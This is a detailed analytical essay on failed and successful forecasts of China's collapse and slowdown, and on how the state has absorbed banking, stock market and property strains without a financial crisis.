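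In the foreword he added in June 2002, Chang described how the collapse would happen. Growing budget deficits, foreign competition after China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO), a change of leadership and a world recession would arrive together. Some minor event in a village or town would then set off unrest that the police could not contain. In *Chang's Reply*, a 2001 answer to critics, he had written that text messages would let protests spread faster than in 1989, as they had in the Philippines in 2001.

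All four pressures eased. China's exports more than quadrupled between 2001 and 2007. Hu Jintao replaced Jiang Zemin as party leader in November 2002, on schedule. By 2007 the government was collecting more than it spent. Chang had treated the slowdown to 7.3% growth in 2001 as a warning sign, but official growth averaged 10.7% over the next ten years. He also wrote that China would get either a funded social security system or a new government, but the pension scheme still needs large subsidies and the same party is in power.

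Chang was right about the banks' bad loans. Yi-feng Tao (2002), in *Will Problems in China's Financial Sector Be the Trigger for Total Collapse?*, noted that the central bank admitted more than 25% of loans at the four largest state banks were bad, and that Western rating agencies put the share at about 50%. But Tao also pointed out that Chang's chapter on the banks concluded they would be the last part of the economy to fall, because Beijing would do anything to keep them alive. Beijing had been paying for their rescue since the banking crisis of 1998.

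Chang postponed his deadline as it approached. In March 2002 he told a hearing at Taiwan's legislature that the government would fall in "five or six years, a decade at the most", the Taipei Times reported. On 29 December 2011 he published a "2012 edition" of the forecast in Foreign Policy, giving the party one more year and telling readers to bet on it. He also wrote that the economy faced either a crash or, "more probably, a Japanese-style multi-decade decline", as quoted in The Dish's *2012* (2011). Japan's political system survived its long stagnation, so a similar decline was a poor reason to expect the party to fall within a year. Foreign Policy later put Chang on its list of the year's worst predictions. His 2016 article "China's Coming Revolution" gave no date.

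### How specialists judged Chang in 2002

In June 2002 the Taiwanese journal Issues & Studies published reviews of Chang's book, most of them by scholars in Taiwan. Several reviewers thought his diagnosis was sound but his prediction was unsupported, and their reasons have held up well.

In *China and the WTO*, Brookings Institution economist Nicholas Lardy (2002) tested the claim that China was already in a slump against two figures that officials had little reason to inflate. Imports had risen by 70% between 1997 and 2001, and customs had to hand over the duty on any imports it reported. Government revenue had risen by 90%, whereas a slump would have reduced it. He also argued that most of the pain of opening up had come before China joined the WTO. The average tariff had already fallen by more than three-quarters from its 1982 peak, and state employers had cut 34 million jobs in four years.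 Lardy expected private firms to create enough jobs to replace those lost, and they did.

The political scientists focused on how discontent would bring down a regime. Chih-Jou Jay Chen (2002), in *A Coming Collapse or a Regime Effective in Managing Dissent?*, found that Chang's book did not explain how this would happen. Chen argued that the 1989 protests grew so large because the party leadership split and the state media briefly took the students' side. Party leaders had since learned to hide their divisions. Workers and farmers protested often, but they had no independent organisations to link protests in different places, so officials could buy off or frighten each group separately. Chen allowed that Chang might still be proved right if a leadership split coincided with well-organised protest.

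Jieh-min Wu (2002), in *Imminent Collapse or Tolerable Instability?*, complained that Gordon Chang's *The Coming Collapse of China* never defined "collapse", which could mean a change of regime, the break-up of the state or mere disorder. Wu expected slow decay instead, because people will put up with a government they dislike if they see no better alternative. Yu-Shan Wu (2002), in *Gordon Chang's the Coming Collapse of China and the Question of Methodology*, thought nobody could accept or reject the prediction without a theory of how such regimes fall. Tao was more worried than the others. The banks were safe in the short run because savers trusted the state behind them, but Tao doubted that this trust could last once foreign banks competed for the best customers.

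### Property and the hard landing, 2010 to 2016

In 2010 the best-known pessimist was Jim Chanos, an American fund manager who had made money by betting against the energy company Enron before it failed. In January he said that China's property bubble was unprecedented but that he was "not calling for an impending crash", Oprita (2010) reported for CNBC. In April he said the bubble might begin to "run its course" in late 2010 or 2011, according to Big Think. He did not predict that the economy or the government would collapse.

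The argument rested on home prices. In an interview excerpted in Sinocism's *Is Jim Chanos Right About A China Real Estate Bubble?*, Chanos said a typical new flat sold for $100,000 to $150,000, while a couple in their thirties earned $7,000 or $8,000 a year. The flat therefore cost 13 to 21 times their annual income. Chanos (2010) added in *A Walk on the (Asian) Wild Side*, a set of slides for investors, that builders had 5.7 billion square metres under construction, 21% more than a year earlier, and that regulators rated 26% of the 7.7 trillion yuan lent to local governments' financing companies as high-risk. He overstated investment as 66% of GDP by using fixed-asset investment; the investment counted in GDP was about 46%.

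Sinocism, a newsletter by Bill Bishop, who owned a flat in Beijing, collected objections to the forecasts of a housing collapse. Rich families from all over the country bought homes in Beijing, so local incomes were a poor guide to what buyers could afford. Most buyers put down at least 20% to 30% in cash, and household debt was only 44% of disposable income. These were good reasons to expect the boom to continue, and it lasted another 11 years. But household debt rose from about 27% of GDP in 2010 to about 62% in 2020, so low borrowing no longer protected the market.

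Developers sold 1.05 billion square metres of floor space in 2010, when Chanos gave his warning, 1.79 billion in 2021 and about 0.88 billion in 2025. He was right about the weakness but predicted the bust a decade too early. An investor could still have made money from his slides before the bust, because he recommended betting against the Brazilian iron ore company Vale, whose shares lost about 90% of their value by early 2016 as Chinese demand for steel slowed. China Merchants Bank, another of his targets, still reports that less than 1% of its loans are bad.

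Nouriel Roubini, famous for warning of the American housing crash, wrote in April 2011 that China would probably suffer a hard landing after 2013. He argued that no country could put half its GDP into new buildings and machines each year without ending up with idle factories and bad loans. "Hard landing" has no fixed meaning, but investors often used it for growth below 5% or 6%. Official growth was 7.4% in 2014 and 7.0% in 2015, and it did not fall below 6% until the pandemic. Roubini was right that the investment rate could not last, but it fell slowly, from about 47% of GDP in 2011 to 38.8% in 2025.

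The Nobel-winning economist Paul Krugman made a similar argument in the New York Times. In December 2011 he asked whether China would break, and said he hoped he was being needlessly alarmist. By July 2013 he was sure that the growth model had reached its limits, and that the only question was "just how bad the crash will be". He argued that China could invest so much only while it had surplus farm workers to staff the new factories. They were running out, so investment would have to fall, and consumers spent too little to fill the gap. The working-age population had begun to shrink in 2012, and consumers still spend a small share of GDP, but the crash did not come.

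Roubini and Krugman may have been closer to right than the official growth rate suggests. The Federal Reserve Board economists' measure shows a slump in 2014–15 that doesn't appear in the official rate. ODI (2014), a report by a British think tank, warned that the 7.0% growth the IMF and the OECD expected for 2015 was too optimistic. The official rate matched that forecast exactly, but growth fell short of it on the Federal Reserve economists' measure. Even on that measure, China had a sharp slowdown lasting about a year, not a collapse.

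In early 2016 the fund manager Kyle Bass bet on a currency crisis in China. He expected bank losses to force the government to print money, and the yuan to fall by as much as 40% over three years. Money was pouring out of the country, and China's foreign reserves fell by about $1 trillion between their 2014 peak and the start of 2017. Three years after the forecast, the yuan had fallen by less than 5%.

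### The party's endgame, 2015

David Shambaugh of George Washington University had far more academic standing than Chang. In March 2015 he wrote in the Wall Street Journal that "the endgame of communist rule in China has begun" (quoted in American Diplomacy's *Is China Cracking Up*, 2015). His evidence was mostly political. Rich families were moving money and children abroad, Xi Jinping was tightening repression, which Shambaugh read as a sign of insecurity, and officials were repeating slogans they no longer believed. He expected the decline to be long and violent, and said nobody could predict when it would end.

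Xi removed the limit on presidential terms in 2018 and began a third term as party leader in 2022. Shambaugh was right that repression would continue and that purges would make enemies inside the party, and the purges have since reached the top of the army. But repression can protect a party as well as weaken it, and the article gave no way to tell which was happening. *Shambaugh's China disaster scenario examined*, a reply published by Australia's Lowy Institute, pointed out that many observers had also expected the party to fall after the Tiananmen killings of 1989, and that economic reform had resumed in 1992.

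Minxin Pei, another American-based political scientist, was more careful. In *Is China's Communist Party Doomed?*, Pei (2012) asked whether the party could fall as the Soviet party had and answered "Perhaps", which no later event could prove wrong.

### Forecasts since 2022

Peter Zeihan, an American geopolitical writer, bases his forecast on demography. In *The End of the World Is Just the Beginning* (2022) and later interviews, he predicted that China would cease to be a unified industrial country within about ten years. He argued that ageing would raise wages and shrink the number of consumers, while the United States would stop protecting the sea routes that bring China its oil and food. The ten years end in the early 2030s, so it is too early to judge the forecast.

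To support his forecast, Zeihan has said that China's population could halve by 2050, to about 700 million. But around 850 million people in China are now under 50, and more than nine in ten of them should still be alive in 2050. They alone would exceed Zeihan's total, even without any births. The UN expects a population of 1,260 million. Zeihan is right that China will age quickly, but the working-age population falls by about 0.9% a year, which is too slow by itself to break up an industrial economy within a decade.

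The investor George Soros suggested in January 2022 that opposition inside the party might deny Xi a third term. Xi got one that October. In August 2023 President Joe Biden called the Chinese economy "a ticking time bomb" and said that China had more people of retirement age than of working age. It had nearly three people of working age for each person over 60. Biden also said that growth was close to 2%, far below the official 2023 figure of 5.2% but not far from Rhodium Group's estimate of 1.5%.

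In January 2024, Bass called the property slump the American financial crisis "on steroids", but China had no systemic banking crisis in the following two years. Other pessimists of this period did not predict a collapse. The economist Adam Posen argued in 2023 that arbitrary rules during the pandemic had left households and firms afraid to spend, a kind of economic "long Covid". Weak consumption since then fits that account. Andrew Erickson, a specialist on the Chinese military, and Gabriel Collins expected Chinese power to peak. In 2020 they advised the United States to hold the line until 2035, which assumes that China will remain a strong rival for years.

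| Forecast | Kind of collapse | Deadline | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chang, 2001 | Regime fall | 2006 to 2011 | Party stayed in power; growth averaged 10.7% |
| Chanos, 2010 | Property bust | From late 2010 or 2011 | Bust began in 2021 |
| Roubini, 2011 | Hard landing | After 2013 | Official growth above 7% until 2015 |
| Chang, 2011 | Regime fall | 2012 | Xi took over from Hu |
| Krugman, 2013 | Economic crash | None | Growth slowed gradually on official data |
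| Shambaugh, 2015 | Regime fall | None | Xi began a third term |
| Bass, 2016 | Currency and banking crisis | 2019 | Yuan fell by less than 5% |
| Zeihan, 2022 | Break-up of the country | Early 2030s | Still open |
| Bass, 2024 | Financial crisis | None | None by the end of 2025 |

Chinese officials and state media now cite the failed forecasts in their own favour, and call the whole body of work "China collapse theory". In September 2023 the foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said that the theory had collapsed and the economy had not. The Global Times, a party newspaper, regularly makes the same point. They are right about Chang's deadlines, but they also apply the label to people who have only said that growth is overstated or consumption is weak. In December 2023 the Ministry of State Security described talking down the economy as part of a foreign strategy and promised to act against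 threats to economic security. The failed forecasts have therefore made accurate criticism easier to dismiss and riskier to publish inside China.

### Forecasts of slower growth

Some economists asked a narrower question, which was how fast China would grow once its boom ended. Pritchett and Summers (2014), in *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean*, gave the most precise answer. Regression to the mean is the tendency of an extreme result to be followed by a more ordinary one. They compared growth in one decade with growth in the next in up to 142 countries, and found a correlation of only 0.24 to 0.36. A country's recent growth therefore says little about its future growth. Their simplest equation for income per head was

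next decade's growth = 2.3% + 0.205 × last decade's growth

China had grown by 9.74% a year per head between 2000 and 2010, which gives a forecast of 2.3% + 2.0% = 4.3%. Allowing for the recent tendency of poorer countries to grow faster than rich ones raised the forecast to 5.0% for 2013–23, slowing to 3.3% for 2023–33.

Lant Pritchett and Lawrence Summers, a former US treasury secretary, also studied how booms end, using 28 periods in which income per head grew by more than 6% a year. The median boom lasted nine years, and median growth afterwards was 2.1% a year. China's boom had already lasted 33 years, longer than any other in their data. They warned that it could end abruptly, as in Brazil, where income per head grew by 5.2% a year until 1980 and then hardly at all for 22 years. They thought China's authoritarian government made a sudden drop more likely, but said their analysis did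 not show that one was inevitable.

Official growth per head was about 5.6% a year from 2013 to 2023, a little above the forecast, and the official figures show no abrupt stop. The least successful variant of the forecast assumed that large countries' booms are especially short-lived, and predicted only 2.8% to 3.3% a year.

*Economic Complexity* (2017) instead judged countries by the competitiveness of their industries, and argued that a country can keep growing fast while its income is low relative to what it can produce. It forecast "some years of fast growth" for China. Growth was 6.7% in 2018 and 6.0% in 2019, so the forecast held until the pandemic, but the phrase is too vague for a stricter test.

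Eichengreen, Park and Shin forecast a slowdown three years before Pritchett and Summers did. Their 2011 paper, *When Fast Growing Economies Slow Down*, found that slowdowns of at least 2 percentage points typically come when income per head reaches about $17,000 in 2005 prices, a level China was expected to reach by 2015 or soon after. In *Prepare for the China slowdown*, Eichengreen conceded that the threshold was only an average and that economics could not predict the exact timing or size of the drop. He and his colleagues revised the threshold in 2013, after newer data showed slowdowns clustering at two income levels, $10,000–11,000 and $15,000–16,000.

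Official growth averaged 8.5% in 2009–15 and 5.7% in 2016–22, so the drop was larger than 2 points, though the pandemic accounts for part of it. The 2011 version of the paper deserves the credit that the Irish Examiner gave the 2013 version for predicting the fall from about 10% to 7.5%, because growth had already fallen to 7.8% by 2013. The 2011 version was right about the direction and size of the fall but slightly late on the date.

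Michael Pettis, a finance professor in Beijing, reached a similar conclusion from arithmetic. Around 2012, household spending was about 35% of GDP. For that share to reach 50% in ten years, household spending would have to grow about 3.6 points a year faster than the economy. If it grew by 7% or 8% a year, GDP could grow by only about 4%. Pettis therefore expected growth of 3% to 4% over the decade. His forecast was too low because the shift to consumption hardly happened, and the household share is still only about 40%. Beijing kept investment high and let total debt rise from under 200% of GDP in 2012 to about 290% in 2024, which Pettis had said it would have to do to avoid slower growth.

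Forecasts of a slowdown can also fail repeatedly. In Equitable Growth's *In Which I Once Again Bet on a Substantial Growth Slowdown* (2015), the economist Brad DeLong admitted that he had predicted one about every ten years since 1975 and had been wrong four times in a row. He then made the same bet for the next decade. Growth did slow, from 7.0% in 2015 to 5.0% in 2025, but on official figures China was still growing much faster than the United States.

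### Forecasts that were too optimistic

Justin Yifu Lin, the World Bank's chief economist until 2012, said repeatedly that China could grow by about 8% a year for another 20 years. Since 2012 official growth has reached 8% only in 2021, in the rebound from the first pandemic lockdowns. *The wage transition in developed countries and its implications for China* (2016) predicted that average wages would keep doubling every 8.4 years until at least 2025, as they had since 1990, because too many people still worked on farms for the rise to stop. That meant wages would grow by 8.2% a year, in line with GDP per head, but GDP per head grew by only 5.3% a year. The paper's slower forecast, of around 6%, was much closer.

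The most optimistic forecast came from Robert Fogel, another Nobel laureate, who predicted in 2010 that China's GDP would reach $123 trillion by 2040. That required growth of 8.4% a year from 2000. Because growth has slowed since 2011, China would now have to grow by about 9% a year to reach that figure by 2040.

Many forecasters have predicted the year in which China's economy would overtake America's at market exchange rates. In the 2001 foreword, Chang mocked optimists who expected it to happen in 2010. China's economy was 40% as large as America's that year. Later forecasts moved the date both earlier and later.

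| Forecaster | Year of forecast | Year China would overtake |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | 2003 | About 2040 |
| Goldman Sachs | 2007 | 2027 |
| The Economist | 2010 | 2019 |
| CEBR, a British consultancy | 2020 | 2028 |
| Goldman Sachs | 2022 | About 2035 |
| CEBR | 2023 | 2037 |

The forecast dates for China's economy overtaking America's moved closer after good years for China and further away after bad ones, a habit that Pritchett and Summers criticised. They recalled that Paul Samuelson's 1961 economics textbook gave the Soviet Union a substantial chance of overtaking America by the 1980s. In 2012 Pettis bet The Economist that China would not overtake America by 2018, and he won. China's economy was about two-thirds the size of America's in 2018 and about three-quarters in 2021, but slow growth, falling prices and a weaker yuan had brought it back to under two-thirds by 2025.

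Small differences in growth greatly change when China's economy would catch up with America's. If the two countries had equal inflation and a steady exchange rate, and America grew by 2% a year, China would catch up in about 15 years at 5% growth and in about 46 years at 3%. Adjusted for the cost of living, China's economy became the world's largest in the mid-2010s, so forecasters who used that measure were right.

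Optimistic and pessimistic forecasts about China have often been equally wrong. *China 2010* (Schafferer, 2003) compared Chang's prediction of collapse with a Japanese prediction that China would become a federation. Neither had happened by 2010.

### Which growth forecasts came closest

The official growth figures may be too high, so the table also gives a low estimate of actual growth. Up to 2016, this is the official rate minus 1.7 points a year, the overstatement that Chen, Hsieh and their co-authors found in tax data. From 2017 to 2021 it is the official rate, and from 2022 it is Rhodium's estimate, with growth in 2022 counted as zero. Where a forecast was for output per head or per worker, the table gives actual growth on the same measure.

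| Forecast | Years | Predicted | Official | Low estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pettis, GDP | 2013–22 | 3–4% | 6.2% | 5.2% |
| Pritchett and Summers, per head | 2014–23 | 5.0% | 5.6% | 4.4% |
| IMF (2013), per head | 2014–18 | 6.5% | 6.4% | 5.3% |
| World Bank (2012), per worker | 2021–25 | 6.2% | 6.0% | 3.6% |
| OECD (2012), per head | 2012–25 | 6.6% | 5.8% | 4.3% |
| Lin, GDP | 2012–25 | 8% | 6.1% | 4.6% |
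| *The wage transition*, per head | 2016–25 | 8.2% | 5.3% | 4.0% |

Pritchett and Summers made the most accurate forecast, which lies between the two measures of actual growth and within 0.6 points of each. The IMF and the World Bank were almost exactly right if the official figures are accurate, and far off if they are not. The World Bank was less accurate for 2016–20, when it expected output per worker to grow by 7.1% a year and the official figure was about 6%. The OECD's forecast runs to 2030, and to meet it China would need growth per head of about 9% a year for the next five years.

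Forecasts that China would slow down as other countries had after their booms have been more accurate than extrapolations of China's own growth, and far more accurate than forecasts of collapse. They were more modest. Pritchett and Summers said they were much surer that growth would slow than of why or when. Chanos was also fairly accurate when he described a weakness in one industry, but was wrong when he gave it a date.

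For the second half of their forecast, from 2023 to 2033, Pritchett and Summers predicted growth of 3.3% a year per head. In 2024 and 2025 the official figure was about 5.2%, and Rhodium's estimates imply about 2.9%.

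## Why severe strains have not become a crisis

Since 1998 China has had insolvent state banks, a stock market crash, capital flight and a housing bust. Only the first meets Laeven and Valencia's test for a systemic banking crisis. Bad debts turn into a panic when lenders all withdraw at once, and each time the state prevented that. Savers, homeowners, banks and local governments have instead absorbed the losses gradually.

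### How a financial crisis starts

Banks borrow for short periods and lend for long ones, so they depend on their own lenders' willingness to renew. Suppose a bank holds loans of 100 yuan. It has financed them with 62 from depositors, 30 in short-term loans from other institutions and 8 of its own capital. If the institutions refuse to renew, the bank has to raise 30 yuan quickly by selling some of its loans. Buyers who know it is desperate might pay only 80% of face value, so it must sell loans of 37.5 yuan:

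37.5 × 0.8 = 30

The bank loses 7.5 yuan on the sale, nearly all of its capital, even if every borrower would have repaid in full. Other banks with similar loans now have to value them at the lower price. Their lenders panic too, which forces more sales.

The size of a debt matters less than whether lenders can withdraw their money. Pettis (2025), in *Using China's Central Government Balance Sheet to "Clean up" Local Government Debt*, considers a financial crisis in China very unlikely because Beijing largely controls the financial system and regulators can change the terms of what banks owe.

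A central bank can stop a run by lending the money needed to repay creditors, as long as the debt is in a currency it can create. In 1997, South Korea's banks and companies owed dollars. When foreign banks refused to renew their short-term loans, the Korean central bank could not print dollars to replace them, and the government had to ask the IMF for help.

Emergency lending prevents the loss from the forced sale, but not the loss from borrowers who can't repay. If 10 of the 100 yuan of loans are worthless, the bank is insolvent even if its lenders don't ask for their money back, and somebody has to absorb the loss.

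### Why lenders in China rarely leave

China lacks most of the weaknesses that brought down South Korea's banks. The table's figures for trade, reserves and foreign assets come from the IMF, and its household figures come from a quarterly debt report by the National Institution for Finance and Development (NIFD), a Beijing think tank.

| Usual source of trouble | Position in China |
|---|---|
| Heavy foreign debt | About 13% of GDP at the end of 2024, roughly half of it in yuan |
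| A deficit that foreigners must finance | Current-account surplus of 3.3% of GDP in 2025 |
| Too few foreign reserves | $3.7 trillion in 2025 |
| A country in debt to the rest of the world | Net foreign assets of 20% of GDP in 2025 |
| Households with more debt than savings | Deposits of 176 trillion yuan and loans of 80 trillion in September 2026 |
| Savers free to move money abroad | Limit of $50,000 per person per year |
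| Private banks that call in loans | State-controlled banks dominate; the six largest hold over 40% of assets |

China's foreign reserves are large compared with its foreign debt but small compared with the money its own savers hold. The broad money supply, which is mostly bank deposits, was 246.5% of GDP in September 2026, or about $54 trillion. If savers moved 7% of it abroad, the reserves would be gone. China's best protection against a run on its currency is therefore the limit on moving money abroad.

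State ownership keeps credit flowing inside the country. When a state bank lends to a city's road-building company, both answer to the government, so the bank renews the loan if officials want it to. Depositors keep their money in the bank because they expect the state to support it. The economist Tom Orlik centres his book *China: The Bubble that Never Pops* on this argument. According to the Lowy Institute's review, Orlik complains that Western analysts study Chinese banks' bad loans and neglect their cheap, stable funding.

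These protections are weaker at smaller banks. In April 2022 several rural banks in Henan province froze withdrawals, and that July depositors protested outside the central bank's branch in Zhengzhou. The authorities repaid depositors in stages, starting with the smallest deposits, and the trouble did not spread to larger banks. The IMF's *People's Republic of China* (2025), a financial system assessment, judged that bank capital was broadly adequate but that risks were elevated, especially at smaller banks with riskier business.

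The trade surplus could also shrink. It reached $133.5 billion in September 2026, but 李 and 李 (2026), in *透过前三季度数据预判2027年宏观对策*, link the export boom to worldwide spending on artificial intelligence. Chip exports that month were 136% higher than a year earlier, and they could fall sharply if that spending slows. A smaller surplus would hurt growth, but China has net foreign assets, so it would not need new foreign loans to cover its foreign payments.

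### The bank clean-up, 1998 to 2005

In the late 1990s many economists feared that depositors would realise the four largest state banks were insolvent and withdraw their money. The banks had lent for decades to state firms that could not repay. In June 1998 a run on Hainan Development Bank forced the central bank to close it.

The rescue began in 1998, when the finance ministry put 270 billion yuan of new capital into the four banks. In 1999 the government set up four asset-management companies, which over the next year bought about 1.4 trillion yuan of bad loans at face value. They paid mainly with ten-year bonds, which the banks accepted because the finance ministry had given written assurances. Between the end of 2003 and 2005 the state used $60 billion of its foreign reserves to recapitalise three of the banks, and the first of them listed in Hong Kong in October 2005.

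A bank that had held a 100-yuan loan to a bankrupt factory now held a 100-yuan state-backed bond. The factory still couldn't pay. By early 2006 the asset-management companies had recovered only about a fifth of the value of the loans they had dealt with, so someone had to cover the rest.

Pettis (2026), in *Who Paid for China's Last Debt Cleanup*, argues that households paid most of the cost without noticing. The government kept deposit rates far below economic growth, and at times below inflation, while banks and their borrowers got cheap money. Pettis estimates that this transferred up to 5% of GDP a year from households between 2001 and 2010.

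That figure looks high. Household deposits were about three-quarters of GDP in 2004, so a transfer of 5% of GDP would mean that deposit rates, at about 2%, were nearly 7 percentage points too low. The gap was that wide if savers should have earned a return equal to nominal GDP growth, but inflation was only 4%. If a fair rate was 6%, households lost about 3% of GDP that year, which is still a very large hidden tax.

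Pettis also blames the clean-up for the fall in consumption from 63.9% of GDP in 2000 to 49.4% in 2010. It was probably one of several causes. Households also saved a larger share of their income in those years, partly because state firms had stopped providing housing, health care and secure jobs. Even so, the rescue left China more dependent on investment and exports.

### The stock market fall and capital flight of 2015 and 2016

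The Shanghai share index more than doubled in the year to June 2015, as millions of small investors bought with borrowed money. Official lending by brokers for share purchases reached about 2.3 trillion yuan. When prices slipped, brokers demanded repayment, investors had to sell, and prices fell further. The index lost about a third of its value in under four weeks. Officials feared that the losses would bring down brokers and then spread to the banks.

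In July 2015, state funds bought shares with credit from the central bank, and regulators barred large shareholders from selling for six months. Regulators also stopped new listings and let about half of all listed companies suspend trading. These measures slowed the forced sales, but the index kept falling and by late January 2016 had lost almost half its peak value.

A second panic began on 11 August 2015, when the central bank lowered its reference rate for the yuan by nearly 2%. Savers and companies expected further devaluation and rushed to buy dollars. Reserves fell by $108 billion in December alone. At that pace the remaining $3.3 trillion would have lasted about two and a half years, though people would have lost confidence much sooner.

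The central bank sold dollars to hold up the yuan, and officials tightened controls on money leaving the country. From late 2016 they examined even modest foreign transfers by companies and discouraged purchases of overseas hotels, film studios and football clubs. Banks made customers promise not to spend their $50,000 allowance on foreign property. The outflow then slowed, though a recovery in growth, helped by new lending, probably contributed too.

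Part of the capital outflow had also made China safer. Robert McCauley and Chang Shu (2016), economists at the Bank for International Settlements, found that Chinese firms had been repaying foreign-currency debt, which left them with less of it to default on.

Small investors who bought near the peak lost the most when the stock market fell. The state spent about $1 trillion of its reserves defending the currency. This helped people who moved their money abroad early, because they bought dollars at an exchange rate the central bank was supporting. People who kept their money in China ended up with less freedom to invest abroad.

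### The property bust and the local debt swaps

Property developers suffered a run. After regulators capped their borrowing in 2020, lenders refused to renew their loans, and Evergrande defaulted with more than $300 billion in liabilities. Commentators asked whether this was China's equivalent of the failure of Lehman Brothers, which deepened the 2008 financial crisis. According to the IMF, more than half of private developers were still in distress at the start of 2026.

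The run did not reach the large banks. Home buyers had usually paid large deposits, and Chinese lenders can pursue a borrower's other assets, so most owners kept paying even as prices fell. The most dangerous moment came in July 2022, when buyers at about 300 unfinished projects threatened to stop paying their mortgages. In response, officials directed banks to lend money to finish homes that buyers had already paid for. By November 2026 banks had approved more than 8.4 trillion yuan of loans to projects on an official "white list", according to *前11月百强房企销售总额降幅收窄* (陈, 2026), though developers have not necessarily received all of that money.

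In *Why the China bubble still hasn't popped* (The Edge Malaysia, 2025), Orlik argues that Chinese officials began deflating the bubble before a crisis, whereas American policymakers ignored excess borrowing until it was too late. But he concedes that the market fell faster than he had expected.

The bust spread to local governments because they had been using land sales to pay their debts. Much of that debt was off the books, owed by companies that cities had set up to borrow for roads, subways and industrial parks. In November 2024 the finance ministry put these hidden debts at 14.3 trillion yuan and announced that provinces and cities would issue 10 trillion yuan of official bonds by 2028 to replace most of them.

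In a typical swap, a city company owes a bank 100 yuan at 5% interest. The city sells a 100-yuan bond at a little over 2%, often to the same bank, and the company uses the money to repay its loan. The bank now has a safer asset that earns less, and the total debt has not changed. The ministry expected the swaps to save about 600 billion yuan in interest over five years.

Pettis objects that whatever the cities save, the banks lose. The banks' profits are already too low, so the government will have to replace the lost income with new capital. In 2025 the central government borrowed 500 billion yuan to add capital to four large state banks. The swaps were not the only reason for that borrowing, but it shows how their cost can fall on the state.

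Many groups have shared the cost of the property bust. Homeowners have lost wealth, foreign investors have lost most of what they lent to failed developers, and builders and suppliers have gone unpaid. Rosen and colleagues report that residents of indebted cities get less from their local governments, whose spending rose by only 0.6% in the first eleven months of 2025, while central spending rose by 6.2%. Some buyers are still waiting for their flats. The IMF estimates that completing those homes or compensating the buyers would take public support of about 5% of GDP over three years, far more than Beijing has offered.

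### Why the same rescue now costs more

How heavy a rescue becomes depends on how fast the economy grows afterwards. The debt ratio changes from one year to the next like this:

next ratio = ratio × (1 + interest) ÷ (1 + nominal growth) + new borrowing

The ratio and new borrowing are shares of GDP, and new borrowing excludes government borrowing to pay interest. The formula uses nominal growth because debts and tax revenue are in current prices.

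Take China's public debt of 127% of GDP, an average interest rate of 3% and a single rescue costing 5% of GDP, with no other new borrowing. With nominal growth of 6%, the sum is

127 × 1.03 ÷ 1.06 + 5 = 128.4

The table repeats the calculation for other growth rates. The last column shows how large the rescue debt would still be after ten years if the government borrowed to pay the interest.

| Nominal growth | Debt ratio after one year | Rescue debt after ten years |
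|---|---|---|
| 10% | 123.9% of GDP | 2.6% of GDP |
| 6% | 128.4% | 3.8% |
| 4% | 130.8% | 4.5% |
| 2% | 133.2% | 5.5% |

The government can pay for the rescue while its debt ratio falls if the economy grows 10% a year, but at 2% growth the rescue becomes a bigger burden every year because the debt grows faster than the economy.

Growth greatly reduced the burden of bad loans in the 2000s. The 1.4 trillion yuan of bad loans that the asset-management companies bought was 14% of GDP in 2000 on current official figures (Pettis gives about 20%). Nominal GDP then grew by about 15% a year, so by 2010 the same sum was 3.4% of GDP. If nominal GDP had grown by 4% a year, its 2025 rate, the sum would still have been 9.5% of GDP in 2010.

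China can offset part of the disadvantage with low interest rates. In November 2026 Xiao Yuanqi, a deputy head of the financial regulator, put the yield on ten-year government bonds at about 1.63%. If the public sector paid that rate instead of 3% on its entire debt of 127% of GDP, it would save about 1.7% of GDP a year. But banks and savers hold most of the debt, so most of that money would come out of their interest income. This is a milder form of the hidden tax that paid for the last clean-up, and it would again leave households with less to spend.

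The same formula explains why debt rose so quickly relative to GDP while prices were falling. In the year to June 2025, total credit grew by 8.9% and nominal GDP by 4.1%, according to Pettis. At those rates, a debt of 303% of GDP rises by about 14 percentage points in a year, even though credit growth was slow by China's past standards.

### The cost of avoiding a crisis

Pettis and Rogoff both accept that China has avoided a financial crisis, but argue that avoiding one has meant years of weak demand and wasted investment. A crisis forces lenders to admit that a half-empty industrial park is worth less than the loan that financed it. If banks keep renewing the loan, the park stays in the accounts at full cost, and they continue lending to borrowers who will never earn enough to repay them.

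The most detailed evidence on property comes from *When Real Estate Stops Driving Growth* (2026), in which Kenneth Rogoff of Harvard and Yuanchen Yang of the IMF compared almost 300 Chinese cities. Fast-growing cities attract builders, so a simple comparison would not isolate the effect of construction on growth. Rogoff and Yang therefore examined how cities that already depended heavily on property responded when building rose or fell across the whole country. Construction raised growth early in the boom, raised it by less each year during the 2010s, and reduced it after 2019. Cities with the largest stock of housing slowed most, and Japanese prefectures showed the same pattern after 1991.

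The method assumes that property-dependent cities were not weak for other reasons. Many were also losing young people or carrying heavy debts, so overbuilding may account for less of their slowdown than the results suggest.

Rogoff and Yang also estimate that a 10% fall in house prices cuts consumption by 1.5% to 2.3%, and that the bust has reduced consumption by 2% to 4% of GDP. If that loss fell entirely on household spending, which is about 40% of GDP, prices must have fallen by a third to two-fifths. The official index of new-home prices has fallen much less, although resale prices have dropped further, so the accuracy of the estimate depends on the price data behind it.

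In an earlier calculation in the IMF's *China's Real Estate Challenge* (2024), Rogoff expected a 20% fall in the size of the property sector to cut output by 5% to 10% over several years, even without a financial crisis. Orlik's figures show property shrinking from 24% of GDP in 2020 to 19% in 2024, a fall of about a fifth relative to the economy. Spread over four years, Rogoff's estimate implies growth 1.25 to 2.5 points lower each year. Kalwasiński estimates that the slump may have cut growth by up to 2 points in 2025, which is within that range.

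State control of the banks may have made the slump longer. Stanford SCCEI's *China's Property Slump Can Curb Growth for Years* points out that Beijing can let banks avoid writing off bad loans and keep lending to troubled developers more easily than Japan's government could. Kalwasiński reports that more than 12% of listed companies now earn too little to cover their interest, over twice the share in 2018. The Lowy Institute's reviewer said that China "needs a good crisis" to clear such firms away.

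Japan's experience counts against that conclusion, and also against delay. Its banks put off admitting their losses for most of the 1990s and then had a crisis in 1997 anyway. Growth remained weak afterwards, so the crisis did not bring the quick recovery the reviewer hopes for. It is better to write off bad debts deliberately while protecting depositors, which is roughly what the IMF recommends for China's failed developers.

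How long Beijing can continue depends on who can still absorb losses. Pettis argues that households can't absorb them again, because their share of national income is already among the lowest of any major economy. Businesses could, through higher wages or more expensive credit, but they would invest less. That leaves the central government, whose debt was only 31.4% of GDP in September 2026. Japan's government began its adjustment with debt of about 40% of GDP and let it rise enormously, which cushioned household incomes. But China's local governments and their companies already owe a great deal, so Beijing can borrow less than its own low debt would otherwise allow.

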